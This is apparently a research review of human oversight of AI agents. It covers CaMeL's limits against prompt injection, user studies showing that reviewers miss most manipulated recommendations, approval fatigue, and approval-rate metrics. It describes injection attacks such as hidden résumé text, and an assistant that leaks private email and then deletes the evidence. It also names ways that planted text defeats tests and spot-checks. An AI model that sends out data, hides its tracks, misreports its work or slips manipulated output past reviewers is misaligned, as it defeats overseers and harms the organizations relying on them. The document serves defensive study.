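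Software can enforce a company's rule that money may go only to accounts on an approved list, but CaMeL's policy check can't distinguish a manipulated comparison of invoices from an honest one. Both come from the invoices, so the interpreter gives them the same record of origin. A rule against showing a manager anything derived from outside text would block every summary she asks for.

Some of CaMeL's designers acknowledge this limit in other papers. *Design Patterns*, which three of them wrote with Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, describes an assistant that sends the day's schedule to the user's boss. Text planted in the calendar can't add a recipient or a new action, but it can "arbitrarily alter the body of the email". Foerster and colleagues, who include two CaMeL designers, say that separation fixes which operations run and in what order, but not the data that pass through them. They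 also showed that misleading content on a screen could steer an agent down the wrong branch of a legitimate plan.

Developers can limit how much one malicious document affects the AI's advice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a pattern in which a separate model call handles each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no or a number. They list résumé screening among its uses. In the recruiter's case, each call could return an applicant's years of experience, and ordinary code could sort the results. Text planted in one résumé then couldn't change another applicant's number or explanation. It could still inflate that applicant's own number, but the recruiter would have a specific figure to check against the résumé instead of a fluent paragraph.

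Separation can also leave ordinary mistakes in place. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw agents return data for a nearby machine or period when they couldn't find data for the requested one. The main agent's program was already set, so it could continue without detecting the substitution. A reviewer of the resulting report would need to check which machine and dates the figures cover.

Tallam and Miller observe that CaMeL does not inspect the agent's final answer to the user. They propose scanning each answer for suspicious links, planted instructions and contradictions with the task. This could catch a summary that repeats a planted line telling the reader to forward a file, but there may be nothing to flag in a summary that leaves out a penalty clause.

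## Testing whether reviewers notice a manipulated recommendation

Filters and separation can't guarantee an accurate summary or ranking, so some manipulated recommendations will still reach the reviewer. Li and colleagues tested how often people notice them. They paid 303 people to do simulated office work with AI assistants after tampering with the assistants' source material, memory or tools. They then asked whether anything in the output had seemed odd, and participants had usually noticed nothing.

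### The experiment

The researchers recruited 329 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and removed 26 who had rushed, ignored the instructions or given worthless answers. The remaining 303 knew AI better than most people. About half used language models every day, and 39 percent worked in IT or other technical jobs.

Each participant completed three of the nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes. The tasks used realistic materials, such as a working mailbox and a set of résumés. In the hiring task, hidden text in one résumé made the assistant overstate that applicant's qualifications. In the medical task, the assistant scored a depression questionnaire and reported a dangerously high result for a patient who was not severely depressed. In a code assessment, a comment in the candidate's program misled the assistant about the program's quality. The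 assistants ran on GPT-4o, which is far behind today's best models, but this matters little because the researchers were testing people. They needed the manipulation to work nearly every time, and in trial runs it worked 98.9 percent of the time.

Each participant saw one of three warnings:

- **Opening notice:** a general disclaimer that appeared once, at the start.
- **Standing reminder:** an icon and a short warning beside every answer.
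- **Interrupting alert:** a dialog box that opened when the assistant produced suspicious output and stopped the work until the participant acknowledged it.

Li and colleagues then asked participants in a questionnaire whether they had noticed "anything unusual or questionable" in the output. The researchers counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Participants who gave either answer had to describe what seemed wrong, and the researchers judged whether the description matched the manipulation.

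### What participants noticed

The table shows how often participants noticed something, for everyone and for two subgroups.

| Warning | All participants | Technical professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening notice | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Standing reminder | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Even with the best warning, reviewers missed three quarters of the manipulations. Correct descriptions of them were rarer, at 2.7 percent with the opening notice and apparently 17.2 percent with the alert. One reason the opening notice did so little is that only 24 percent of recipients confirmed seeing it.

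High stakes didn't make participants more observant. They rated the medical task the most serious of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed its manipulation only 7.3 percent of the time. Confidence didn't predict detection either. Before the tasks, about three quarters of participants felt sure they could spot problems in AI output. They noticed 8.0 percent of manipulations and the less confident participants noticed 8.9 percent, a difference well within chance, so a manager can't identify the best reviewers by asking them how careful they are.

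Technical professionals did slightly worse than everyone else under all three warnings. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox". They suggest that experts judge the quality of an assistant's output but assume that the material it worked from was sound. In the task where an assistant recommended a malicious software package, no professional noticed anything, compared with 8.1 percent of the others. But the gaps in the table are only three to four points and could be due to chance, and the gap in the software task reflects only a few people.

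*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, suggests that expertise helps. In the study, 36 people built small Python functions with a coding agent that sometimes delivered faulty code. Some faults were silent, meaning the code still passed the automatic checks. Self-described beginners found and fixed 16.7 percent of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced programmers 57.1 percent. Participants had to judge the code itself and could run it, so their programming skill was directly relevant. That skill is less help in spotting that a recommended package is the wrong one.

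### Six patterns of thought

Li and colleagues sorted participants' written comments into six patterns that lead people to miss a manipulation:

- **Task-focused tunneling:** the person concentrates so hard on finishing the job that she has no attention left for anything else.
- **Partial verification:** she checks the first few results, finds them correct and accepts the rest.
- **Utility override:** she knows there is a risk but sets it aside because the assistant is so useful.
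- **Transparency preference:** she takes a security warning as a sign that the system is well made.
- **Algorithmic adherence:** she assumes that an assistant that performs well must also be safe, and leaves the judgment to it.
- **Vigilance degradation:** good experiences make her less careful over time.

The researchers think these patterns reinforce one another, with usefulness leading to less checking and eventually none. That is a reasonable reading of the comments, but a 40-minute session can't show a decline over time. The first pattern has the clearest practical implications. A recruiter who wants three names by noon isn't looking for tampering, and a general reminder that AI makes mistakes gives her nothing specific to look for.

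### When an alert helped

The interrupting alert increased noticing much more in some tasks than in others. For cover letters, noticing rose from 6.3 percent under the opening notice to 40 percent under the alert, and for web research it rose from 9.8 to 50 percent. It rose only from 7.9 to 15 percent for travel booking and from 9.3 to 15 percent for email.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. The manipulated cover letter contained the German word "Universität" in place of "University", which a participant could find by rereading the letter. The web research contained invented citations, which a participant could test by looking one up. In the travel task, the assistant had added $10 to one company's fare, and its comparison contained no sign of the change. In the email task, the assistant had sent private information to an outsider and then deleted both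 its reply and the message that prompted it, so rereading the mailbox would not have revealed the exchange.

An alert can make a reviewer stop, but she still needs evidence she has time to check. An alert on a résumé ranking would probably work like the one in the travel task unless the request also showed each applicant's years of experience beside the original résumé.

Warnings could also backfire. Participants who saw the reminder or the alert and still missed the manipulation often reported trusting AI systems more after the session than before it. One wrote that the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". In the alert group, those who missed the manipulation rated the experience as more pleasant than those who noticed it (4.59 vs. 3.96 out of 5). A company that judges its warnings by user satisfaction could therefore keep one that mostly reassures people who were deceived.

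### What the percentages count

Li and colleagues measured whether participants noticed the manipulation, but a reviewer protects an organization only by rejecting the recommendation. Someone may find a ranking slightly odd and submit it anyway, or reject it for an unrelated reason. In the programming study, participants recognized the silent fault in 30 of 71 cases by testing the code, but failed to fix it in four of those 30.

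The paper's text and tables also disagree about the size of the groups. The text gives 101, 103 and 99 people for the three warnings and describes the groups as balanced, but the tables give 183, 60 and 60. Only the table figures reproduce the paper's overall noticing rate of 14.1 percent, since the figures in the text would give about 18 percent. If the tables are right, about 20 people did each task with the interrupting alert, so the 40 percent for cover letters is eight people and the 15 percent for email is three.

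The percentages also fit counts of tasks better than counts of people. If 183 people did three tasks each, 8.6 percent is 47 of 549 tasks. Elsewhere, Li and colleagues classify 85 of the 303 participants (28 percent) as having noticed a manipulation, presumably in at least one of their three tasks. The figure of 8.6 percent of participants in the abstract therefore makes individuals look less observant than they were.

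The most serious gap is that every task contained a manipulation, so the study can't show how often participants would have answered "yes" or "unsure" when nothing was wrong. Suppose people who see an alert report something odd in 20 percent of honest tasks. Then the alert's 25 percent would mean that it mostly made them more suspicious. If they do so in 2 percent of honest tasks, the alert helped them find manipulations. The correct descriptions suggest that it did some good, but they don't show how much. Every group also received a warning, so 8.6 percent isn't quite a baseline. And participants never saw a false alarm, so they couldn't learn that alerts can be wrong, as reviewers in a real office would.

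The questionnaire may have influenced the results too. Its final item for the cover letter task told participants that one letter had contained manipulated content and asked how serious this was. If participants answered straight after each task, they began the second task knowing what the study was about, which would raise the noticing rate. If they answered at the end of the session, as another part of the paper implies, they had to remember details from several tasks earlier, which would lower it.

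### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured what people did as well as what they noticed. A dark pattern is a web design that steers users toward something they wouldn't otherwise choose, such as a pre-ticked consent box. Much as in prompt injection, the reviewer watches an agent work through material that someone else has arranged to mislead, but the manipulation comes from the page's design rather than a planted instruction.

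The study used 16 purpose-built websites, each with one dark pattern. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone. On the other eight, they supervised OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, by watching a recording of it. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as refusal.

On average across the 16 designs, 72 percent of participants avoided the manipulation when they worked alone and about 85 percent did when they supervised. For the ticked consent box, the share rose from 33 to 80 percent. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in 10, no change in 4 and a decline in 2. About 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's result can change a percentage by about nine points.

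Much of this improvement may come from Operator itself. When the researchers tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. In those 11 tasks, a supervisor could succeed by doing nothing. The other five are closer to real approval requests because the agent left the decision to the user. In those five, an average of 33 percent of people working alone avoided the manipulation, compared with 54 percent of supervisors. In one of them, only a third of supervisors avoided a data-sharing clause buried in a long box of terms.

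Participants were also less attentive when supervising the agent. They reported seeing nothing deceptive in 66 percent of supervised tasks, compared with 59 percent of the tasks they did alone. Four people said they looked only at the product the agent picked, and two inspected only the tab it opened. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on screen, and often missing actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

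Supervisors often avoided a manipulation without recognizing it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. This caution was useful, but every website contained a manipulation, so the study can't show how many legitimate tasks the same caution would have stopped. The researchers didn't tell participants what the study was about, but the questionnaire after each task defined deceptive design and asked whether they had seen any, which may have made them more alert in later tasks.

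People working without an agent aren't reliably better at noticing planted content. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* tested six agents and 39 people on web pages with planted content, including instructions in the fine print, and found that people also fell for many of the attacks.

### Running a test on one's own reviewers

These studies had two main faults that an organization can avoid in its own tests. Participants never saw an unmanipulated version for comparison, and the questions revealed the purpose of the study.

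The organizer should start with genuine recommendations and alter the assistant's output by hand. Planting instructions in the source documents would test the assistant as well as the reviewer, and could disturb real work. In the hiring example, the organizer would take an accurate ranking of invented applicants, move the five-year candidate from fourth place to second and write a fluent reason for it. A colleague who knows that something is wrong should look for the fault, using only what the reviewer can open. If she can't find it, the organizer should drop the case. Cases need to vary in difficulty. In the programming study, participants resolved 8 percent of the silent faults in one task and 75 percent in another, so if the cases change between two rounds, the effect could easily be mistaken for a change in the reviewers.

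Each altered case needs an unaltered version. Half the reviewers see one version and half see the other, and the organizer swaps the groups for the next case. The same cases then show how often reviewers reject altered recommendations (the catch rate) and how often they reject unaltered ones (the false block rate). Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, similarly mixed acceptable and excessive actions. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 11 that the task required and 7 that went beyond it. Those who had to approve every action allowed 40.3 percent of the excessive ones and 94.1 percent of the necessary ones, which is a catch rate of about 60 percent and a false block rate of about 6 percent. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) also measured both, and found that people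 using a conventional prompt approved 55.0 percent of unsafe requests and 91.7 percent of legitimate ones.

Catch rates can vary widely between cases, so a single overall rate can be misleading. Yan's participants allowed a public post about the user's trip 21 percent of the time and an unrequested phone call to the airport 88 percent of the time. A test made up only of alarming requests would make reviewers seem better at catching manipulation than they are.

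Reviewers should not be able to guess which cases are tests. A participant in the programming study who had seen her first results said that "there might be a trap" and checked more thoroughly from then on. Seeing the agent fail may have the same effect for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it is a good reason to space altered cases apart. Altered cases should also be rare, look like the day's other work and appear at different hours, since scrutiny may fall during a long session.

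Complete secrecy would be hard to justify to employees. An organization can instead tell its staff once, well in advance, that it sometimes tests the review process with invented cases, without saying when. This may make people a little more careful, but if the policy is permanent, that extra care is part of how they normally work. Yan's consent form similarly disclosed only part of the study, describing it as about collaboration with an AI assistant without mentioning that the agent would overstep.

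The main measurement should be whether the reviewer approved, refused or corrected the recommendation. Testers should wait until the whole round is over to ask reviewers whether they suspected anything, because once one reviewer is asked, everyone will know what to look for. The software also has to hold each test request so that approving it has no effect.

Small tests give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If reviewers refuse 5 of 20 altered cases, the catch rate is 25 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 11 to 47 percent. With 50 refusals out of 200, the interval narrows to about 20 to 31 percent, or somewhat wider if a few reviewers supply most of the answers. Most organizations will have to pool results across a team and several months, which also makes it harder to blame one person for one miss.

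The same cases can serve as training. Li and colleagues recommend letting people experience a simulated attack because more than 90 percent of those who noticed one under the reminder or the alert said they would be more cautious in future. But these people were only stating an intention, and they had already noticed the attack. Dissanayake and colleagues have better evidence because they measured behavior. Participants resolved 27.8 percent of silent faults in the first round and 51.4 percent in the second, after seeing the results of their first solutions. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with the format or from expecting a trap. Their confidence hardly changed, and of those who missed a fault in either round, 79 percent had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organization that shows reviewers what they missed should test them again some weeks later, with new cases,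 before it treats the improvement as lasting.

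## Why reviewers stop examining requests

Li and colleagues' participants missed most manipulations in a session of about 40 minutes, so a long day of approvals can't explain the misses. Researchers had studied similar lapses for decades before anyone supervised an AI agent, in computer users dismissing dialog boxes, operators relying on automated systems, screeners searching for weapons and tumors, and doctors overriding prescription alerts. Each of these cases also differs from approving AI output in ways that affect which remedies are likely to work.

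### Repeated dialogs

*Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) is a field experiment on habituation in which 80,000 users of an online privacy tool each saw one of twelve versions of a consent dialog. Polite wording and buttons that presented the choice as voluntary made people less likely to agree. The more a dialog looked like a software license agreement, the more blindly people accepted it, presumably because they had clicked through so many of those agreements.

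If an AI product uses the same box to ask about opening a file and paying an invoice, reviewers may likewise learn to recognize the box and stop reading what is in it. Agreeing to the privacy tool's terms wasn't necessarily a mistake, though, so the experiment shows that people react to a dialog's appearance, but not how often this harms them.

Browser warnings are a closer comparison, since ignoring one can be dangerous. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million security warnings. Users clicked through 70.2 percent of Chrome's certificate warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm a website's identity. The most common type, triggered by an unrecognized certificate issuer, made up 56 percent of these warnings, and users clicked through 81.8 percent of them. Warnings about expired certificates made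 up 17.6 percent, and users clicked through 57.4 percent of those. Users also dismissed the most common type faster.

Akhawe and Felt consider this pattern consistent with warning fatigue. The evidence is indirect, because they compared types of warning and didn't follow individuals as they saw more warnings. An expired certificate may also get more attention because the site used to work.

In the same data, users heeded most malware warnings, clicking through only 7.2 percent of Firefox's and 23.2 percent of Chrome's. Nearly all malware warnings were correct, whereas certificate warnings often result from a website's own misconfiguration. People may be more willing to heed warnings that are usually correct, although the two kinds of warning also differed in wording and appearance.

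Approval requests are more like certificate warnings, because nearly all of them concern harmless actions. They are probably even easier to dismiss, because they arrive as a normal step in work the user asked for, whereas a browser warning signals that something may be wrong. A second confirmation is unlikely to help much, since 84 percent of Firefox users who made the first two clicks needed to bypass a certificate warning also made the third.

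### Automation that usually works

Besides automation bias, people who rely on a machine can show complacency, the psychological term for failing to monitor it closely enough. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.

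When a programmer answers email while an agent works, each approval request interrupts her, and the quickest way back to her email is to approve. This explanation fits less well for a reviewer whose only job is to answer requests. She has no competing work, so clearing her schedule wouldn't improve her decisions, but she can still accept a wrong recommendation because the assistant has usually been right.

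Prompt injection makes this trust more dangerous. A reviewer who has learned to look only for the absurd results an ordinary malfunction might produce won't notice a manipulated result that looks normal.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. They suggest having reviewers record a view first. This would suit a recruiter, who could choose three applicants before seeing the assistant's ranking, though it would use up much of the time the assistant was meant to save. It would not suit a programmer approving an agent's commands, who has no particular command in mind until the agent proposes one.

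### Rare targets

Harmful requests are rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, pointed this out for tasks such as finding knives in luggage and tumors in mammograms. According to a later study, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, they found that people missed 7 percent of targets when targets appeared in 50 percent of trials, and 30 percent when targets appeared in 1 percent.

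Very rare targets can be even harder to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites findings that trained radiologists and airport security officers have the same difficulty with rare targets.

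Researchers first explained these misses as a change in judgment, with people becoming more willing to answer that there is no target when they seldom see one. Eye-tracking studies then showed that people often fail to look at a rare target, and sometimes look at it but still reject it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested whether boredom was part of the cause. Their 60 participants each searched 1,420 displays for a T among L shapes. The T appeared in 10 percent of displays for one group and 50 percent for the other. After one in four displays, the researchers asked whether the participant had been thinking about something else.

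People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for much of the effect of target rarity. Dewis and colleagues still think rarity has some effect of its own. Participants reported their mind wandering but the researchers didn't induce it, so the study can't establish that mind wandering caused the errors. If it did, a reviewer who answers harmless requests all afternoon may miss a harmful one because she has stopped thinking about the task.

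Much of this should also apply to AI approvals, where harmful requests may be far rarer than 1 in 100. But a T is visible on the screen and looks the same every time, whereas a harmful request may be a payment, a deleted file or a biased shortlist, and the evidence may be in another document. People can also miss manipulations that are common. All of Li and colleagues' tasks contained one, and participants missed most of them.

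A seeded test will probably also overstate the catch rate on ordinary days if it makes harmful requests much more common than they normally are. Suppose 0.1 percent of real requests are harmful and the organizer alters 2 percent of all requests for the test. Reviewers are then looking for something about twenty times as common as usual. In Yan's simulated day, more than a third of the actions were excessive, and participants might well have allowed a larger share of those if they had made up only one action in a thousand.

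Researchers have struggled to stop people from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's team, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, increased detection, but they also increased false alarms. The subtitle of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* states that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. An organization therefore shouldn't assume that inserting test cases will make its reviewers more careful, even if it measures their catch rate well.

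### Overriding prescription alerts

Hospital prescribing systems warn doctors about problems such as possible drug interactions, and doctors can usually override the warnings. As alerts accumulate, a doctor may override one that matters along with many that don't. Mitchell and colleagues draw on a 2017 study by Ancker and colleagues of how workload, complex work and repeated alerts contribute to alert fatigue. They propose a similar check for AI agents, in which an organization tracks whether reviewers disagree with the agent less often over time or as its work becomes more complex.

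With both prescription alerts and approval requests from AI agents, the easiest click lets the work continue. But a prescription alert warns about a doctor's own decision, and she may have information about the patient that the software lacks, so her override can be a considered judgment. With an AI agent, the software has made the decision and the reviewer often has less information about the details than it does, so a quick approval is less likely to reflect her own knowledge.

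Reviewers may override most alerts because most are irrelevant, so a high override rate doesn't prove carelessness. A falling rate of disagreement with an agent is also ambiguous, because the agent may have improved or reviewers may have stopped examining its requests. To find out which, an organization has to examine a sample of the decisions or use a seeded test.

### When skipping the check is reasonable

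Approving without reading can be a sensible choice for the person doing it. Suppose a check takes 30 seconds and 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. A reviewer who checks everything spends 30,000 seconds, or about 8.3 hours, for each harmful request she meets. Because she won't catch them all, each one she catches costs more:

hours per harmful request caught = hours per check ÷ (share of requests that are harmful × catch rate)

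The result is 10.4 hours at a catch rate of 80 percent, 13.9 hours at 60 percent, and 33.3 hours at 25 percent. If only 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, each figure is ten times as high.

Whether checking is worth the reviewer's time depends on the harm it prevents. If an hour of her time is worth $60, checking 1,000 requests costs $500. If each harmful request would cost the company $10,000 and she catches 60 percent of them, her checks prevent an average loss of $6,000 per harmful request, so the company should want her to check.

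Her own incentives may differ from the company's if her manager judges her on how much work she finishes, because the 8.3 hours reduce her own results while the company bears most of the loss. On these figures, she is better off skipping the checks if she bears less than about 8 percent of the loss (500 ÷ 6,000). If she approves every request without reading it, she will also be right 999 times out of 1,000, and each correct approval gives her another reason to continue. Akhawe and Felt similarly say that clicking through false certificate warnings, which misconfigured websites often trigger, may be "safe and rational".

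This argument has weaknesses. The rate of 1 in 1,000 is invented, and few organizations know their own rate. An average also hides large differences between requests. Thirty seconds of review may be wasted on a request to read a file but is well worth spending on a large payment. An attacker who knows that people approve a certain type of request without looking can choose that type.

Reviewers also find ordinary mistakes, which are more common than attacks. If 1 request in 50 contains an error worth fixing, a reviewer who checks everything finds one every 25 minutes. That may justify reading the requests even if she never encounters an attack. As AI systems make fewer ordinary mistakes, reading each request becomes less useful, although a successful attack may do as much harm as before.

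### How experienced developers check their agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers about how they supervise coding agents. All but one used agents several times a week. The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. They agreed on a plan with it, divided large jobs into small ones and set limits, for example by listing things it must never delete. They reviewed the results afterward but rarely watched the agent work.

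How closely developers reviewed the results depended on the project. One said of serious software, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another let the agent "run wild" when building a prototype for a demonstration. Reviewing was tiring partly because an agent asked to fix one fault might change code elsewhere, so developers had to start again after each correction. They also found code harder to understand when they hadn't written it. One spent considerable time working out how to make a small change such as adjusting a font size.

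They coped by using four rules of thumb:

- **Trust the plan.** If the agreed plan looked right, developers assumed that the agent had followed it.
- **Trust the tests.** If the code passed its automatic tests, they took it to be correct.
- **Spot-check.** They glanced over the changes, the agent's explanation or a summary, and looked for anything out of place.
- **Trust the agent on unfamiliar ground.** When they didn't know a programming language or library, they relied on the agent's judgment.

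Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these rules as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone could read, rather than laziness. The rules are reasonable defenses against an agent's ordinary mistakes, but planted text can get around each of them. An agent may read the text after the developer has approved its plan. Code containing a backdoor can pass every test if none was written to detect backdoors, much as the silent faults passed tests in Dissanayake and colleagues' programming study. An agent may also give a false account of its work in a summary that looks fine at a glance.

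One developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and had more confidence in the result when the agents agreed. This helps if the agents make independent mistakes, but less if both read the same manipulated page, because attacks that work on one model often work on others.

The interviews record what developers say they do, but don't measure how many faults they missed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. When the interviews took place in July and August 2025, the participants gave agents fairly small tasks, which Dhanorkar and colleagues think made it easier to go without live monitoring. Agents can now do software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. A developer who reads only the result of such a task has far more to check at once.

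### Whether supervising AI wears away the skill it needs

Mitchell and colleagues make a more pessimistic argument, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". As a machine takes over the routine work, the human operator gets less practice and loses track of what is going on. The cases left over are the unusual ones, which need the most skill and the best understanding of the situation, so the operator is poorly prepared for them.

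Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents by adding a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on human ratings and other signs of user approval. A tired reviewer approves fluent, confident plans without studying them. If developers treat those approvals as evidence of success, training could produce agents whose plans are even easier to approve without thought. The risk is plausible given this training, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential effect and don't measure it.

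There is some evidence that people lose skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on loss of skill, reduced vigilance and weaker critical thinking among people who use automation for long periods. They also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. That result suggests that people put in less mental effort while using the tool, but it doesn't show that they write worse afterward. For coding agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on developers' own accounts and on interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, and Passi is an author of both papers.

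Better evidence would come from testing reviewers without AI help before and after months of using it, and comparing them with similar people who hadn't used it. An organization could also use seeded tests to see whether its reviewers' catch rate fell over the same period.

Even if reviewers do lose skill, the effect on their decisions depends on what they are checking. Advanced programmers did much better than beginners in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, so losing programming skill would probably make someone worse at reviewing code. But Li and colleagues found that technical professionals noticed no more manipulations than other people. Maintaining a recruiter's judgment is worthwhile, but it won't reveal hidden text that the software has extracted from a résumé.

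Supervision doesn't have to make people worse, either. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study improved once they saw their first results. Most reviewers get no such feedback, because a harmful request they approve may never come to light. The slogan is more convincing for people who approve requests for months without learning which decisions were wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns documents for the user to judge, they say, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions in the middle of a long plan, and agents are improving faster than people can learn their weaknesses. They agree that better explanations and logs are necessary, but say these won't help someone who has been reviewing for too many hours or doesn't understand the work.

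### Tiredness, learned trust and lack of expertise

A reviewer with approval fatigue may be tired after hours of work, or she may be fully alert but have learned from hundreds of harmless requests that reading them is pointless. A reviewer who lacks the expertise to judge a request can look just as inattentive, even on her first day. Seeded tests can help an organization distinguish these causes.

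| Cause | Likely pattern in seeded tests | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Catch rate falls during a shift and recovers after rest | Breaks, shorter sessions, sharing the work |
| Learned trust | Catch rate is low even early in the day, and lower after months of harmless requests | Fewer harmless requests, feedback on missed cases |
| Lack of expertise | Reviewers can't find the fault even when told there is one | A reviewer who knows the subject, training, regular practice without AI |

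The organizer should use equally difficult cases at different hours, because harder work may arrive later in the day. To test for lack of expertise, she can return a missed case after the round and ask the reviewer to find what is wrong with it.

Rest and training won't change the mind of a reviewer who has concluded that checking isn't worth her time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rewarding careful review and removing output targets that discourage it. They also recommend that the person who approves an action not benefit from its approval. A company can arrange this for payments or hiring, but someone who uses an agent for her own work is usually both the reviewer and the person who wants the task finished.

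## Measuring whether approvals still involve scrutiny

Most products that ask for approval log the answers, so the approval rate is often the first figure an organization has about its reviewers. Anthropic publishes this rate for Claude Code, its coding agent, which until August 2026 asked users on every plan by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93 percent of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gave 97 percent.

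If the company counted the same way both times, refusals fell by more than half in five months. This could be because users stopped reading, newer models proposed fewer commands worth refusing, or the mix of users changed.

Anthropic takes the 97 percent as a sign that many people click without reading, and points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. The contrast suggests that people will reject a request that gives them something to think about, but it is weaker evidence that they neglect commands. A plan contains many choices that a user may have preferences about, and rejecting it is a natural way to ask for a different plan. A command that follows from an agreed plan leaves little to object to, so even a perfectly attentive user would reject far more plans than commands.

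### Requests that never appear

Many users have arranged to see fewer approval prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five percent allowed every shell command. Another 43 percent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data too. Sixty-two percent had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off.

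Commands that run under these permissions never enter the approval rate. An organization that measures only its reviewers' answers will therefore overestimate its protection, which also depends on how many harmful actions reach a reviewer at all:

share of harmful actions stopped = share that reach a reviewer × catch rate

If standing permissions let half of the harmful actions run without review, and the reviewer refuses 60 percent of the rest, review stops 30 percent of all harmful actions.

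### How experienced users supervise

People who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with about 750 did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops.

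Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article from the news site The Decoder, reports that the same users do not intervene "much more often". Both descriptions are consistent with a rise of four percentage points.

The reasons for the interruptions matter more than the number. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them. In 32 percent the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had all the help they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have stopped a harmful action, but none of the common reasons was clearly to prevent harm. An interruption also has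 to come before any action that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

Anthropic gives other reasons for caution. Software is unusually easy to test and compare before release, experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more input, and the default settings push newcomers toward approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have been more trusting from the start.

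### Why a high approval rate proves little

In a report that accompanies the 2026 *Singapore Consensus*, an international agenda for AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that approval of every action is "already showing strain". They recommend relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. An organization that follows this advice needs to measure reliability, and a long record of approvals is a poor measure.

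Suppose two reviewers each answer the same 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Harmless requests refused | 290 of 9,990 | 299 of 9,990 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 10% |
| False block rate | 2.9% | 3.0% |

Both refuse 300 requests and approve 9,700. The reason they look alike is that a refusal rate mixes two rates in very unequal proportions. If h is the share of requests that are harmful, then:

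refusal rate = h × catch rate + (1 − h) × false block rate

Here only one request in a thousand is harmful (h = 0.001), so a reviewer who goes from catching no harmful requests to catching all of them raises her refusal rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. The approval log is therefore a fairly good measure of how often reviewers refuse harmless requests, but a very poor measure of how often they refuse harmful ones.

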